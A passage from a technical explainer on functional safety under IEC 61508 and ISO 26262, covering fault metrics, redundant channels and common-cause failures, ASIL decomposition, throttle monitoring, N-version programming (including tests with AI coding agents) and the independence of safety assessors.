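| Single-point fault metric | At least 90% | At least 97% | At least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 90% |
| Violations of the safety goal per hour | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁸ |

The standard puts ASIL B in brackets for all three targets and ASIL C in brackets for the latent fault metric. Brackets mean a requirement is optional at that level, according to Omnex's *ISO 26262:2018 Overview for Functional Safety Engineers* (2019).

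Suppose the safety-related hardware in a steering unit has 1,000 failures per billion hours. At ASIL D, the single-point fault metric allows at most 10 of these to be dangerous by themselves, and the latent fault metric allows at most 99 of the other 990 to stay hidden. A unit at these limits would meet both percentages but fail the third target, which requires fewer than 10 violations per billion hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). The percentages are still needed because a developer could otherwise meet the third target by using optimistic failure rates for the parts and adding little fault detection.

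All three numbers cover only random hardware failures. ISO explains that an ASIL is mainly about preventing systematic failures and that these numerical targets are additional, whereas IEC 61508 states the SIL itself as a probability.

### When switching off is not safe

The pressure trip is fail-safe, and ordinary electric power steering comes close because it still has a mechanical column. *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, by Becker, Brewer and colleagues, contrasts electric power steering with full steer-by-wire, in which the steering wheel only sends electrical signals and there is no column as a backup. A full steer-by-wire system has to be fail-operational, meaning it must keep working after a fault.

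ISO's guidelines for steer-by-wire cars, ISO 19725, appeared in May 2026 and define separate safe states for the car and its steering. The car is in a safe state once it has slowed to 10 km/h or less and warned the driver. The steering's safe state is to keep steering until then, with faulty parts isolated and the remaining spare channels active. Loss of steering is rated ASIL D, but the remaining risk needs no ASIL once the car is below 10 km/h and the driver has been warned.

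A car can use two modes of operation between a fault and its safe state. In degraded operation, the system continues with fewer functions or lower performance, such as a lower top speed. Emergency operation keeps the car safe after the reaction to a fault until it reaches its safe state, and ISO 26262 requires a limit on how long this mode can last without unreasonable risk. A car may use both at once by steering on its one remaining channel while it slows down.

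The limit exists because a second fault could now disable the steering completely. If the remaining channel fails once in a million hours, the chance that it fails during a ten-minute drive to a safe place is about one in six million. If the owner ignores the warning and drives for another 100 hours, the chance is one in 10,000.

ISO 19725 also requires the car to brake itself to a standstill if steering is completely lost and automatic braking still works. One reason is that drivers then tend to turn the wheel further instead of braking immediately. The guidelines apply only to manual driving, in which the driver holds the wheel. A driverless car needs at least as much protection, because it has no driver to brake.

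Switching to a spare computer can also cause an accident if it happens too late or makes the wheels jerk. Kaihara and colleagues therefore used a "hot standby", in which the second computer runs the same calculations as the first, with the same timing and settings, but does not drive the motor until the first one fails. When they caused a failure in a simulator and in a real car, the second computer took over within 10 milliseconds and the car's path did not visibly change. The real car made a low-speed turn, so the evidence for motorway speeds comes from the simulator.

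### New rules on diagnostics, and what self-tests miss

Self-test equipment can fail too, and assessors often argue with developers about how much testing the tests themselves need. According to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), the coming third edition of the standard clarifies how to treat hidden failures in diagnostics, and software safety requirements will have to cover how the software detects and reports its own faults. Gofore hopes the clarification will end disputes over "diagnostics of diagnostics". It was describing a draft, so the published wording may differ.

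Better diagnostics will still miss many of the mistakes behind systematic failures. ISO counts every software fault among them. Self-tests can catch such a mistake when its effects look abnormal, for example when a program freezes or requests more steering force than the motor should ever produce. They cannot catch it when the system behaves exactly as specified and the specification is wrong. (The lane-keeping camera that cannot make out worn markings raises a related problem, which a later section covers.)

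Suppose the specification sets the pressure trip at 16 bar, but the vessel can safely hold only 10. The sensors agree with each other, the processor and memory pass their tests, and the valve moves freely. At 11 bar the valve stays open because the pressure hasn't reached the specified limit. The yearly proof test misses the mistake too, because the technician checks that the valve closes at 16 bar. To find it, somebody has to check the 16 bar setting against the vessel's design calculations.

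## Separate channels and the problem of shared causes

If the only valve on a feed line jams open, a pressure trip cannot stop the flow, even if a self-test has already found the fault. Designers can add a second channel with its own sensor, logic unit and valve. The second channel greatly improves protection against faults that affect one channel at a time, but helps much less against a cause that disables both.

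### How channels vote

With more than one channel, designers must decide what happens when the channels disagree. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can stop the feed by itself. In a two-out-of-two arrangement, both channels must signal a stop, and in a two-out-of-three arrangement, any two must.

The choice trades missed trips, in which the pressure rises and the feed continues, against false trips, which stop production for no reason. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each channel has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous rise in pressure and a 1% chance per month of giving a false signal. The results below assume that the channels fail independently and that staff clear any false signal by the end of the month.

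| Arrangement | Chance of a missed trip | Chance of a false trip in a month |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| One out of two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Two out of two | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two out of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |

A one-out-of-two system misses a trip only if both channels miss it (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), but it trips falsely if either channel does (1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02). A two-out-of-three system makes either error only if at least two channels make it, with a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003.

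Owners may accept the false trips of a one-out-of-two system if the plant is cheap to restart. If a shutdown is expensive or restarting is dangerous, they often pay for a third channel. Staff can then also take one channel out of service for testing while the other two protect the plant.

### Keeping protection apart from control

A trip must also be separate from the ordinary controller, so that one fault cannot both cause an emergency and disable the protection against it. Suppose the trip and the controller read the pressure from the same sensor, and the sensor sticks at a low value. The controller adds more feed because the pressure seems low, and the trip stays idle for the same reason.

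Plants therefore usually give the trip its own equipment. Lundteigen describes safety measures as "built on top" of process control, for situations that normal control does not handle adequately. IEC 61508 requires a company to develop the controller as a safety-related system too, unless the controller is separate from the protection and independent of it. This requirement is a strong reason to keep them apart, because controllers are large and engineers change them often.

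Control and protection were easier to separate before the 1980s, when trips used electromechanical relays. Programmable equipment now does both jobs, so the two can share a supplier, a programming tool or a network. In some systems, separation is impossible. Lundteigen gives the examples of machinery and railway signalling, where safety often depends on the control functions themselves, which then fall within functional safety.

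### The yearly-test example with two channels

The single-channel trip in the previous section had a rate of undetected dangerous failures, λ, of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a proof test every T = 8,760 hours. Its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) was λT/2, or 4.4 × 10⁻³. Suppose the plant adds an identical channel, and either channel can trigger the trip.

If the channels fail independently, each has failed after t hours with a probability of about λt, so both have failed with a probability of (λt)². The average of t² between 0 and T is T²/3, which gives:

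PFD = (λT)²/3 = (8.76 × 10⁻³)²/3 = 2.6 × 10⁻⁵

Squaring the single-channel average would give 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low because each channel is most likely to have failed at the same time of year, just before the test.

But some causes affect both channels. Deposits from the same liquid can clog both sensors, a technician can miscalibrate both on the same morning, and a fire can destroy both cables in a shared duct. Engineers usually represent these common-cause failures by β, the share of a channel's dangerous failures that also disable the other channel. Shared failures behave like those of a single channel with the rate βλ, while the remaining failures, with the rate (1 − β)λ, still have to coincide:

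PFD = ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With β = 5%, the calculation is:

- separate failures that coincide: (0.95 × 8.76 × 10⁻³)²/3 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁵
- shared failures: 0.05 × 8.76 × 10⁻³/2 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁴
- total: 2.4 × 10⁻⁴

The trip would fail on about one demand in 4,100, compared with one in 39,000 when the calculation leaves out shared causes. Shared causes account for about 90% of the total failure probability and move the result from the SIL 4 range to the SIL 3 range.

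More channels barely help, if a shared cause disables all of them:

| Arrangement | PFD without shared causes | PFD with β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| One out of two | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two out of three | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One out of three | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

Halving β would reduce the two-channel figure to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, a much larger improvement than adding a third channel would bring. Designers can halve β by using different kinds of sensor, separate cable routes and different maintenance staff. Testing the channels six months apart also halves the shared term, provided that staff who find that one channel has failed check the other immediately.

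Few plants have enough failures to measure β. Part 6 of IEC 61508 instead provides a checklist of factors such as separation, diversity and training, and converts the score into a β between 0.5% and 10%. The largest term in the calculation therefore depends mostly on judgement.

### Splitting a requirement between two elements

ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which developers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, assign them to separate channels, and may develop each to a lower ASIL. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* explains that each channel must be able to satisfy the original requirement alone. The two channels must also be sufficiently independent. If they are not, both keep the original ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

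| Original level | Allowed splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The table is easy to remember with QM as 0, A as 1, and so on up to D as 4, because the two parts of each split then add up to the original level. The letter in brackets is that original level, which still applies to some of the work, such as integrating the two elements.

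To meet the ASIL D goal that the brakes shall not apply fully without a request, developers could write the braking software to ASIL B(D) and add a separate ASIL B(D) circuit that blocks full pressure unless it receives its own valid request. If either one works, the car will not brake fully on its own. With D(D) + QM(D), the circuit alone would have to meet the goal, to ASIL D, and the braking software would need only ordinary quality management.

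*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives the usual reasons for splitting a requirement. A complex element may be unable to meet a high ASIL, meeting it may cost too much, or a supplier may have developed the part without following ISO 26262.

Decomposition concerns systematic failures, such as software mistakes, and does not relax the numerical targets for random hardware failures. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped develop the standard, reports that some companies apply decomposition in ways that do not fully match its intent.

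### Independence and freedom from interference

To justify a split, developers carry out a dependent-failure analysis. They look for common causes, which affect both elements from outside, and for cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes the other to fail. For the two braking elements, they would check whether both use the same power supply, clock or wheel-speed signal, whether heat or water could reach both, and whether both contain code from the same library.

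Freedom from interference is a weaker condition than independence. It means that no failure can cascade from one element to another and violate a safety requirement. Independence also requires that no common-cause failure can violate one. For example, two programs on one processor may have freedom from interference because neither can disturb the other, but they are not independent if both stop when the processor loses power.

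ISO 26262 covers freedom from interference and independence in separate clauses of Part 9. Freedom from interference is enough when an entertainment program with no safety task runs beside a safety program. Decomposition needs independence because both elements protect against the same hazard.

ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical and electronic manufacturers' association, describes how one program can interfere with another by overwriting its memory, taking up its processing time, or corrupting or delaying its messages. Developers can prevent this interference or detect it in time to react. To detect overwriting, for example, a program can store a second copy of each important number with every bit inverted and compare the two copies whenever it reads them. At ASIL C and D, developers typically also need a memory protection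 unit, hardware that blocks a program from writing outside its own area.

Without such measures, mixed software is only as trustworthy as its least rigorously developed part. The alternative is to develop all of it to the highest ASIL present. ZVEI recommends this where most of the software is safety-related, but warns that even ASIL software can contain errors and that this design does not stop them from spreading.

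### Three levels of monitoring in an electronic throttle

In a car with an electronic throttle, sensors measure the accelerator pedal's position, and a control unit, rather than a cable, moves the throttle, a flap that lets air into the engine. A working group of German carmakers standardised a way to monitor this system, called E-Gas. Adventure's *EGAS Architecture Concept*, a post on an engineer's blog, describes the three levels of E-Gas monitoring.

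Level 1 is the function itself, which reads the pedal, sets the throttle and checks its own sensors and motor. A software fault in it could open the throttle by 60% when the driver has pressed the pedal only 10% of the way.

Level 2, function monitoring, is meant to catch this. It is a separate program, usually on the same processor, that calculates the maximum engine torque allowed for the pedal position and compares it with an estimate of the actual torque. If the engine produces too much torque for too long, level 2 limits it.

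If the processor miscalculates, level 2 may be wrong too. Level 3, controller monitoring, therefore uses a separate chip that sends the processor test questions and checks the answers. Unlike a simple watchdog, this check can also reveal wrong arithmetic. If the answers are wrong or late, the chip cuts power to the throttle motor and a spring moves the flap to an almost closed position.

The guidelines behind the concept call for simple monitoring that depends as little as possible on the driver's reaction. They allow the system to stop the engine only when no other controllable reaction remains. The car must also test its shut-off paths in every driving cycle, because a broken path is a latent fault.

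The three levels are only partly independent. Level 3 tests the processor but has no information about what the driver wants. If a false pedal reading reached both programs, level 1 would open the throttle, level 2 would accept the result, and level 3 would find no fault in the processor. Designers therefore fit two pedal sensors with separate power supplies and different output curves. If the two signal wires touch, their signals become equal, which the software can detect as implausible.

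Even the early analysis of such a system is long. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Van Eikema Hommes, Becker and Najm, 2018) derives five safety goals and 204 safety requirements for a diesel version.

### The dispute over Toyota's throttle

A 2013 court case depended partly on whether the monitoring in a Toyota throttle was independent enough. Toyota had recalled millions of vehicles after complaints that the cars accelerated by themselves, and NHTSA, the American road safety agency, had asked NASA to examine the electronics.

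In February 2011 the US Department of Transportation announced that NASA had "found no evidence" that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations. The only causes the two agencies had identified were mechanical ones, sticking pedals and trapped pedals. The Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, went further and said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas," as IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* recorded. NASA's engineers considered the electronics an unlikely cause, but wrote that the lack of proof did not mean that such a failure could not occur.

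The trial, Bookout v. Toyota, took place in Oklahoma in October 2013 and concerned a 2005 Camry that crashed in 2007, injuring the driver and killing a passenger. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied Toyota's confidential code for months, testified for the plaintiffs that a single software task both calculated the throttle angle and ran many of the checks on it. A memory error that stopped this task could therefore leave the throttle open and disable those checks. A second chip monitored the main processor, but Barr said it would not reliably detect that the task had stopped. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, also testifying for the plaintiffs, said that both pedal signals passed through one converter on that second chip, so a single fault there could corrupt both.

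Toyota's lawyers argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. The jury found Toyota liable, awarded three million dollars and concluded that the company had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

The plaintiffs' side had deliberately stopped the task in a test car, and the throttle stayed open. This is good evidence that the failure was possible, but it does not show that the task stopped by itself in the Camry that crashed. Such an error leaves no trace once the engine is off. The jury only had to decide what was more likely than not. NASA's search found no fault, but that cannot rule one out in software this complex. Toyota's code is still confidential, so outside engineers can't check Barr's reading of it.

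After the 2011 findings, NHTSA considered requiring brake override systems, which close the throttle when the driver brakes. An override helps only if the fault that opens the throttle does not also disable the override.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so some designers use N-version programming, in which several teams write different programs from one specification and the outputs are compared. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its wing flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed for too long. If separate teams made unrelated mistakes, engineers could multiply the programs' failure probabilities, as in the two-channel calculation without shared causes.

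Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

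The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. The researchers used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more should fail on the same input if their failures were independent:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this comes to about 127 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, almost ten times as many and about 100 standard deviations above the expected value. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

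One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of geometry, and said that none of the shared mistakes came from the specification.

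Majority voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average group of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about one.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of the method, and several former students argued that the experiment had used a casual process, small programs and too little testing, and that rigorous development would have removed most of the mistakes. In their own study of six programs, only one pair among 82 early faults was identical.

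In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that reported failure rates. They also pointed out that different mistakes can make programs fail on the same input, which matters because voting compares the programs' outputs. The UCLA study had not tested whether programs failed independently. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs and a method close to UCLA's did test this, and it also rejected the hypothesis of independence.

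The reply is convincing on independence, especially because one of the critics, John Kelly, had worked on the NASA experiment. It is weaker on whether a better process would reduce shared failures, because neither side had compared processes in a controlled trial. All these studies also used students. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem and accepted that N-version programming might still be useful.

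AI has made extra versions easier to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment by giving its specification to AI coding agents from several companies. Among the 48 programs that passed the entry test, two or more failed together on 429 inputs in a million, against an expected 115. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a drop of about two thirds, compared with about 95% in 1986. However, the agents' programs were more reliable than the students' on average, and 68% of the groups did not fail at all.

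In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 short programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and groups of programs from the same model achieved less than 30%. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages.

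Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting also cannot catch a clear but wrong requirement, such as the 16 bar limit in the previous section, because every team will program the same number.

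## Independent review before a system is released

Self-tests, proof tests and a second channel do not detect an error in the specification, such as the 16 bar limit on a 10 bar vessel. Both standards therefore require people to check specifications and designs before a system goes into service. Human approval covers a version of the system, which may then act thousands of times without further approval.

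### Five checks on one wrong number

The checks have similar names. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide mainly for the process industry, notes that many people confuse the audit with the assessment.

| Check | Question | Who does it, and on what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the output of this phase meet the requirements set for it? | Usually project engineers, on one document, part or program at a time | Checklists and test records |
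| Validation | Does the finished system meet its safety requirements? | Usually a test team, on the complete system | Test report |
| Confirmation review (ISO 26262 only) | Is this key document convincing evidence of safety? | A reviewer, on one document, such as the hazard analysis | Report with a judgement |
| Functional safety audit | Do people follow the planned procedures, and do the procedures work? | An auditor, on procedures and records | Findings and recommended improvements |
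| Functional safety assessment | Does the system achieve functional safety? | An assessor, on all the evidence, including the results of the other checks | Recommendation to accept, accept with conditions or reject |

Most of these checks could miss the mistaken 16 bar limit. Engineers who verify the trip's program against its specification will find 16 bar in both. Validation also compares the trip with the specification, so the trip passes again. An auditor may find that everybody followed the procedure for writing specifications. Verifying the specification against the hazard analysis would reveal the mistake, but only if the hazard analysis gives the right pressure.

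The functional safety assessment should catch flaws in the requirements, because assessors also check whether the requirements are complete, consistent and sufficient. The ISA Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), a British guide, likewise defines the assessor's job as judging whether the safety requirements suit the planned use and whether the system meets them.

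### How independent an IEC 61508 assessor must be

IEC 61508 defines three levels of independence. An independent person takes no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it, but may belong to the same department. An independent department is separate from the departments that do the work. An independent organisation also has separate management and other resources.

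For the design and construction of the safety system, the minimum level of independence depends on the highest SIL among its safety functions. For the other phases, such as hazard analysis and plant operation, it depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Both scales have four steps and lead to the same levels of independence, so one table can show them, although a SIL 3 function does not necessarily protect several lives.

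| Design and construction | Other phases: typical consequence of a failure | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Minor injury | Person |
| SIL 2 | Serious permanent injury, or one death | Person or department |
| SIL 3 | Several deaths | Department or organisation |
| SIL 4 | Very many deaths | Organisation |

A colleague in the same department who had no part in the project could therefore assess a SIL 1 trip. Where the table gives two options, the pre-publication text of the first edition (IEC, 1997) lists reasons for choosing the more independent one: little experience with similar designs, greater complexity, a novel design or technology, and a lack of standardised features.

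That text only "highly recommended" these levels and let a company use a lower one if it explained why. The 2010 edition's table makes them the minimum, according to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*.

Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required For Functional* explains that a large firm may use its own assessors as an independent organisation if their management and resources are separate from those of the developers. A small firm may have to hire someone from outside even when only an independent person is required.

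Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) warns that many companies discover too late that an arrangement acceptable at SIL 2 is not acceptable at SIL 3. By then, the intended assessors may already be working on the project team. The table supports this warning, though Intertek and Yokogawa both sell assessments and so gain when companies hire outside assessors.

The current table covers only the assessment. For verification, the 1997 text let the degree of independence depend on industry standards and factors such as project size. The 2025 draft of the third edition adds a binding Annex B with separate tables of minimum independence levels for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment together. The draft also gives the audit its own clause. Companies whose project engineers verify each other's work will need to check this practice against the tables once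 the edition is published.

### When assessors look at a plant

IEC's overriding rule on timing is that an assessment must take place before the hazards are present, which in practice means before the plant starts up. IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, suggests five stages:

1. after the hazard analysis and the safety requirements specification
2. after the design
3. after installation and validation, but before start-up
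4. after some experience of operation
5. after a modification, or before the plant is taken out of use

The 61508 Association says that operators often plan only the third assessment. That satisfies the timing rule, but the assessor would then find the 16 bar limit only after the company had bought the equipment, written the program and tested both. Assessing late doesn't save work either, because the assessor still has to check the same things.

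There is no set method for the assessment. In the association's suggested process, the assessor prepares a checklist and the project team appoints a contact person to collect the evidence. The assessor then goes through the evidence clause by clause, discusses open questions with the team and writes a report. This is practical, but the team under assessment selects much of what the assessor reads. The standard allows for this by giving assessors access to everyone involved and to all relevant information. Assessors still have to notice what is missing, and the association says that the most serious failings tend to be in areas that nobody has addressed.

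The simpler machinery standards, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, do not explicitly require a functional safety assessment.

### ISO 26262's four levels of independence

ISO (2018) groups confirmation reviews, audits and assessments together as "confirmation measures" and defines four levels of independence for them in Part 2 of ISO 26262:

- **I0:** the company should carry out the check but does not have to. If it does, the checker must not be the author of the work.
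- **I1:** the company must carry out the check, and the checker must not be the author.
- **I2:** the checker must also come from outside the author's team, and so report to a different direct superior.
- **I3:** the checker must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

| What the checker examines | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
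|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis; hazard analysis | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Safety plan; functional safety concept; technical safety concept; safety analyses; safety case | – | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Integration and test strategy; safety validation specification | – | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
| Processes (audit); achieved functional safety (assessment) | – | – | I0 | I2 | I3 |

A dash means the standard makes no recommendation either way. Summaries of this table are not always reliable. Omnex's summary, for example, gives I2 instead of I3 for the functional safety concept at ASIL D.

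The hazard analysis needs an I3 reviewer even if every hazard is rated QM. This makes sense because the hazard analysis sets the ASIL, which determines how independent almost every later check must be. If a team rated a hazard too low and a teammate reviewing the rating missed the mistake, the later checks that might have caught it could also be less independent.

Even I3 does not require an outside company. Omnex points out that ISO 26262 has no provisions for third-party certification. The standard instead requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Reviewers and assessors may also appoint assistants who meet only I1. At ASIL D, people who work alongside the authors may therefore do much of the detailed reading, although the independent reviewer must check their input for bias.

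### An ASIL D brake, from hazard analysis to release

Suppose a carmaker is developing a new version of an electronic brake. The team begins with an impact analysis, which lists what has changed since the previous version and how those changes affect safety. An I3 reviewer judges whether the list is complete.

The team then rates the hazard of unintended full braking on a motorway. If the team rates controllability as C2, the hazard is assigned ASIL C. The I3 reviewer of the hazard analysis asks for the reasons behind the rating and, if they are weak, reports that it should be C3, which raises the hazard to ASIL D. The final assessor must then come from another department, whereas ASIL C would have allowed someone from another team in the same department.

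The safety plan, which comes next, schedules the later checks and states how independent each checker must be. The safety manager writes it, and ISO 26262 allows the project manager, who is responsible for the whole project, to be the safety manager. An I3 reviewer therefore checks whether the planned work is sufficient and whether the team has good reasons for anything it leaves out.

In the functional safety concept, the team splits the requirement between the braking software and the separate blocking circuit, each at ASIL B(D). The reviewer judges whether the two can be independent. The split does not generally reduce how independent the checkers must be, because confirmation measures follow the ASIL of the safety goal, according to Omnex. ISO makes an exception for the technical safety concept, whose reviewers may take the lower ASIL into account.

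Other reviewers examine the technical safety concept, the safety analyses, the test strategy, the validation specification and the safety case. An auditor checks whether the team followed its processes. The assessor decides how broadly and deeply to look, and considers all these results along with any assessment reports from suppliers. ISO 26262 recommends planning the assessment by the start of system-level development and carrying it out in steps from then on.

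The 2018 edition made these measures "objective oriented", according to the foreword to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). An assessor may judge whether the work achieves the standard's objectives instead of checking it against every requirement. This suits unusual designs but makes the result depend more on the assessor's competence.

### Whether a manager may overrule the assessor

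A project can continue after a reviewer criticises the work. Confirmation reviews must be finished before the release for production, but not before the next phase begins. If information from an earlier phase is missing, the team may continue as long as the gap creates no unreasonable risk. Designers could therefore work on a brake for months after a reviewer has criticised its hazard analysis.

The assessor has more power at the end:

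| Assessor's recommendation | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | Nothing further for the assessment |
| Conditional acceptance | Carry out the corrective actions that meet the stated conditions |
| Rejection | Carry out adequate corrective actions and repeat the assessment |

The person responsible for the release, not the assessor, makes the final decision. That person may approve the release only if there is enough evidence for confidence in functional safety, and signs a document that records the version, the configuration and the date. If the assessor rejects the brake, the standard requires the company to correct the problems and repeat the assessment before releasing the brake.

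After a rejection, ISO 26262 does not require the same assessor to repeat the assessment, so a company could appoint someone more sympathetic. It also sets no explicit deadline for the corrective actions after a conditional acceptance, although a manager who released the brake with a serious condition still open would struggle to claim that the evidence was sufficient. Since the standard is voluntary, only a customer, an approval authority or a court can penalise the manager, whom they can identify from the signature.

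ISO 26262 does not require an assessment at ASIL A and makes it optional at ASIL B, so a project at either level may have no assessor.

Approval covers only the version that the assessor examined. If the brake changes afterwards, the company must repeat or add to the relevant checks and update the release, even if the car is already in production.

IEC 61508 assessors also finish by recommending acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. Yokogawa notes that the plant's owner remains responsible for safety even after delegating the work to contractors.

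### Whether independent review finds mistakes

Reviewers have good reason to start with the specification. The 61508 Association cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in which specification mistakes had caused almost half of the serious incidents. The study covered only 34 incidents, so the exact share is unreliable.

According to the association, assessors commonly find incomplete specifications. The missing details typically include how often the plant will need the safety function, how fast it must respond, what counts as successful action and what should happen when the equipment detects its own fault. Any of these gaps could undermine the calculations in the previous sections. For example, if the specification gives no response time, nobody can tell whether a valve that takes 20 seconds to close is fast enough.

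These are practitioners' observations, though, and they do not show that the reviewers found the gaps because they were independent. A careful colleague on the same team might have found them too. To test this, independent and internal reviewers would need to examine the same designs, ideally with mistakes planted in them, but such comparisons are rare.

In the first round of Khastgir and colleagues' workshop, described earlier, three groups gave the same collision three different ASILs. If any group had reviewed another's work, it would have challenged the rating. This suggests that independent review is useful for exposing disagreement, but it does not show which group is right.

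ISO 26262's levels of independence concern who reports to whom. They protect a reviewer from a manager who wants the product released, but the reviewer and the designer may share a misconception they both learned at university. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers who worked separately still misunderstood the same geometry.

Even a separate company may fail to challenge a safety case, as an aircraft accident showed. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, an official inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot air duct. A safety case drawn up mostly by BAE Systems in the years before the accident should have identified the danger. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, had acted as independent adviser to the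 Ministry of Defence's project team.

BAE Systems had left many hazards open or unclassified but presented the work as complete. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had not read BAE's reports or otherwise checked the work, asked no intelligent questions at the decisive meeting, and then supported accepting the work. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

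Neither standard governed the Nimrod, but QinetiQ was organisationally separate from BAE Systems by IEC 61508's definition, so it had the independence required for SIL 4. However, QinetiQ lacked a clear role and made too little effort. To prevent this, both standards require competent assessors, a plan that states the scope of the assessment and a written judgement. These requirements make a careless assessment easier to recognise afterwards, but a company can still meet them formally without a careful assessment.

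The Nimrod case is also not evidence of how often independent review fails, because successes are much harder to count. When an assessor finds a fatal mistake in time, there is no accident and no public inquiry.

### Who pays the assessor

An assessor is usually an employee or contractor of the company whose product they assess. An assessor who rejects the product may lose a promotion or the next contract. A company can also choose an assessor with a reputation for leniency.

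Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence that a reviewer's independence matters. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

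One reply is that assessors depend on their reputation. A certificate from a firm known to approve everything is worth little to a buyer or in court. But reputation keeps assessors careful only if buyers can tell good assessments from bad ones, which may take years because dangerous failures are rare.

In the car industry, the customer also checks the supplier's work. A brake supplier's assessment report goes to the carmaker, whose own assessor must consider it before judging the complete vehicle. The carmaker has a reason to read the report critically because it will face recalls and lawsuits if the brake is dangerous. But it also has a launch date to meet and employs the assessor, both of which could make its review less critical.

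Companies can also protect assessors from pressure. ISO 26262 lists warning signs of a poor safety culture, including undue influence on assessors, "stacking the deck" when choosing reviewers, and treating people who disagree as troublemakers. The list is only guidance, and a company that behaves this way is unlikely to report itself.

The 61508 Association advises assessors to be less critical and more understanding if a team becomes defensive. A team that trusts the assessor will probably disclose more, but the advice is risky if the assessor softens the findings as well as the tone.

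Changing who pays would not be enough. QinetiQ worked for the Ministry of Defence, not for BAE Systems, and still accepted the flawed safety case. Repeating a sample of assessments, as the researchers did with the measurements in Gujarat, would give assessors a reason to be thorough no matter who pays them. Accreditation bodies already do something similar when they inspect certification companies, but they do not usually inspect the in-house assessors whom both standards allow. Repeating a safety assessment is also harder than repeating a pollution measurement, because two careful, competent assessors may disagree.

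## What plant operators are relied on to do

Once a plant is running, its operators and maintenance staff can still prevent or cause an accident. IEC 61508 lets designers count them as part of a safety-related system, but IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, has more specific rules for relying on them.

### What IEC 61508 asks about people

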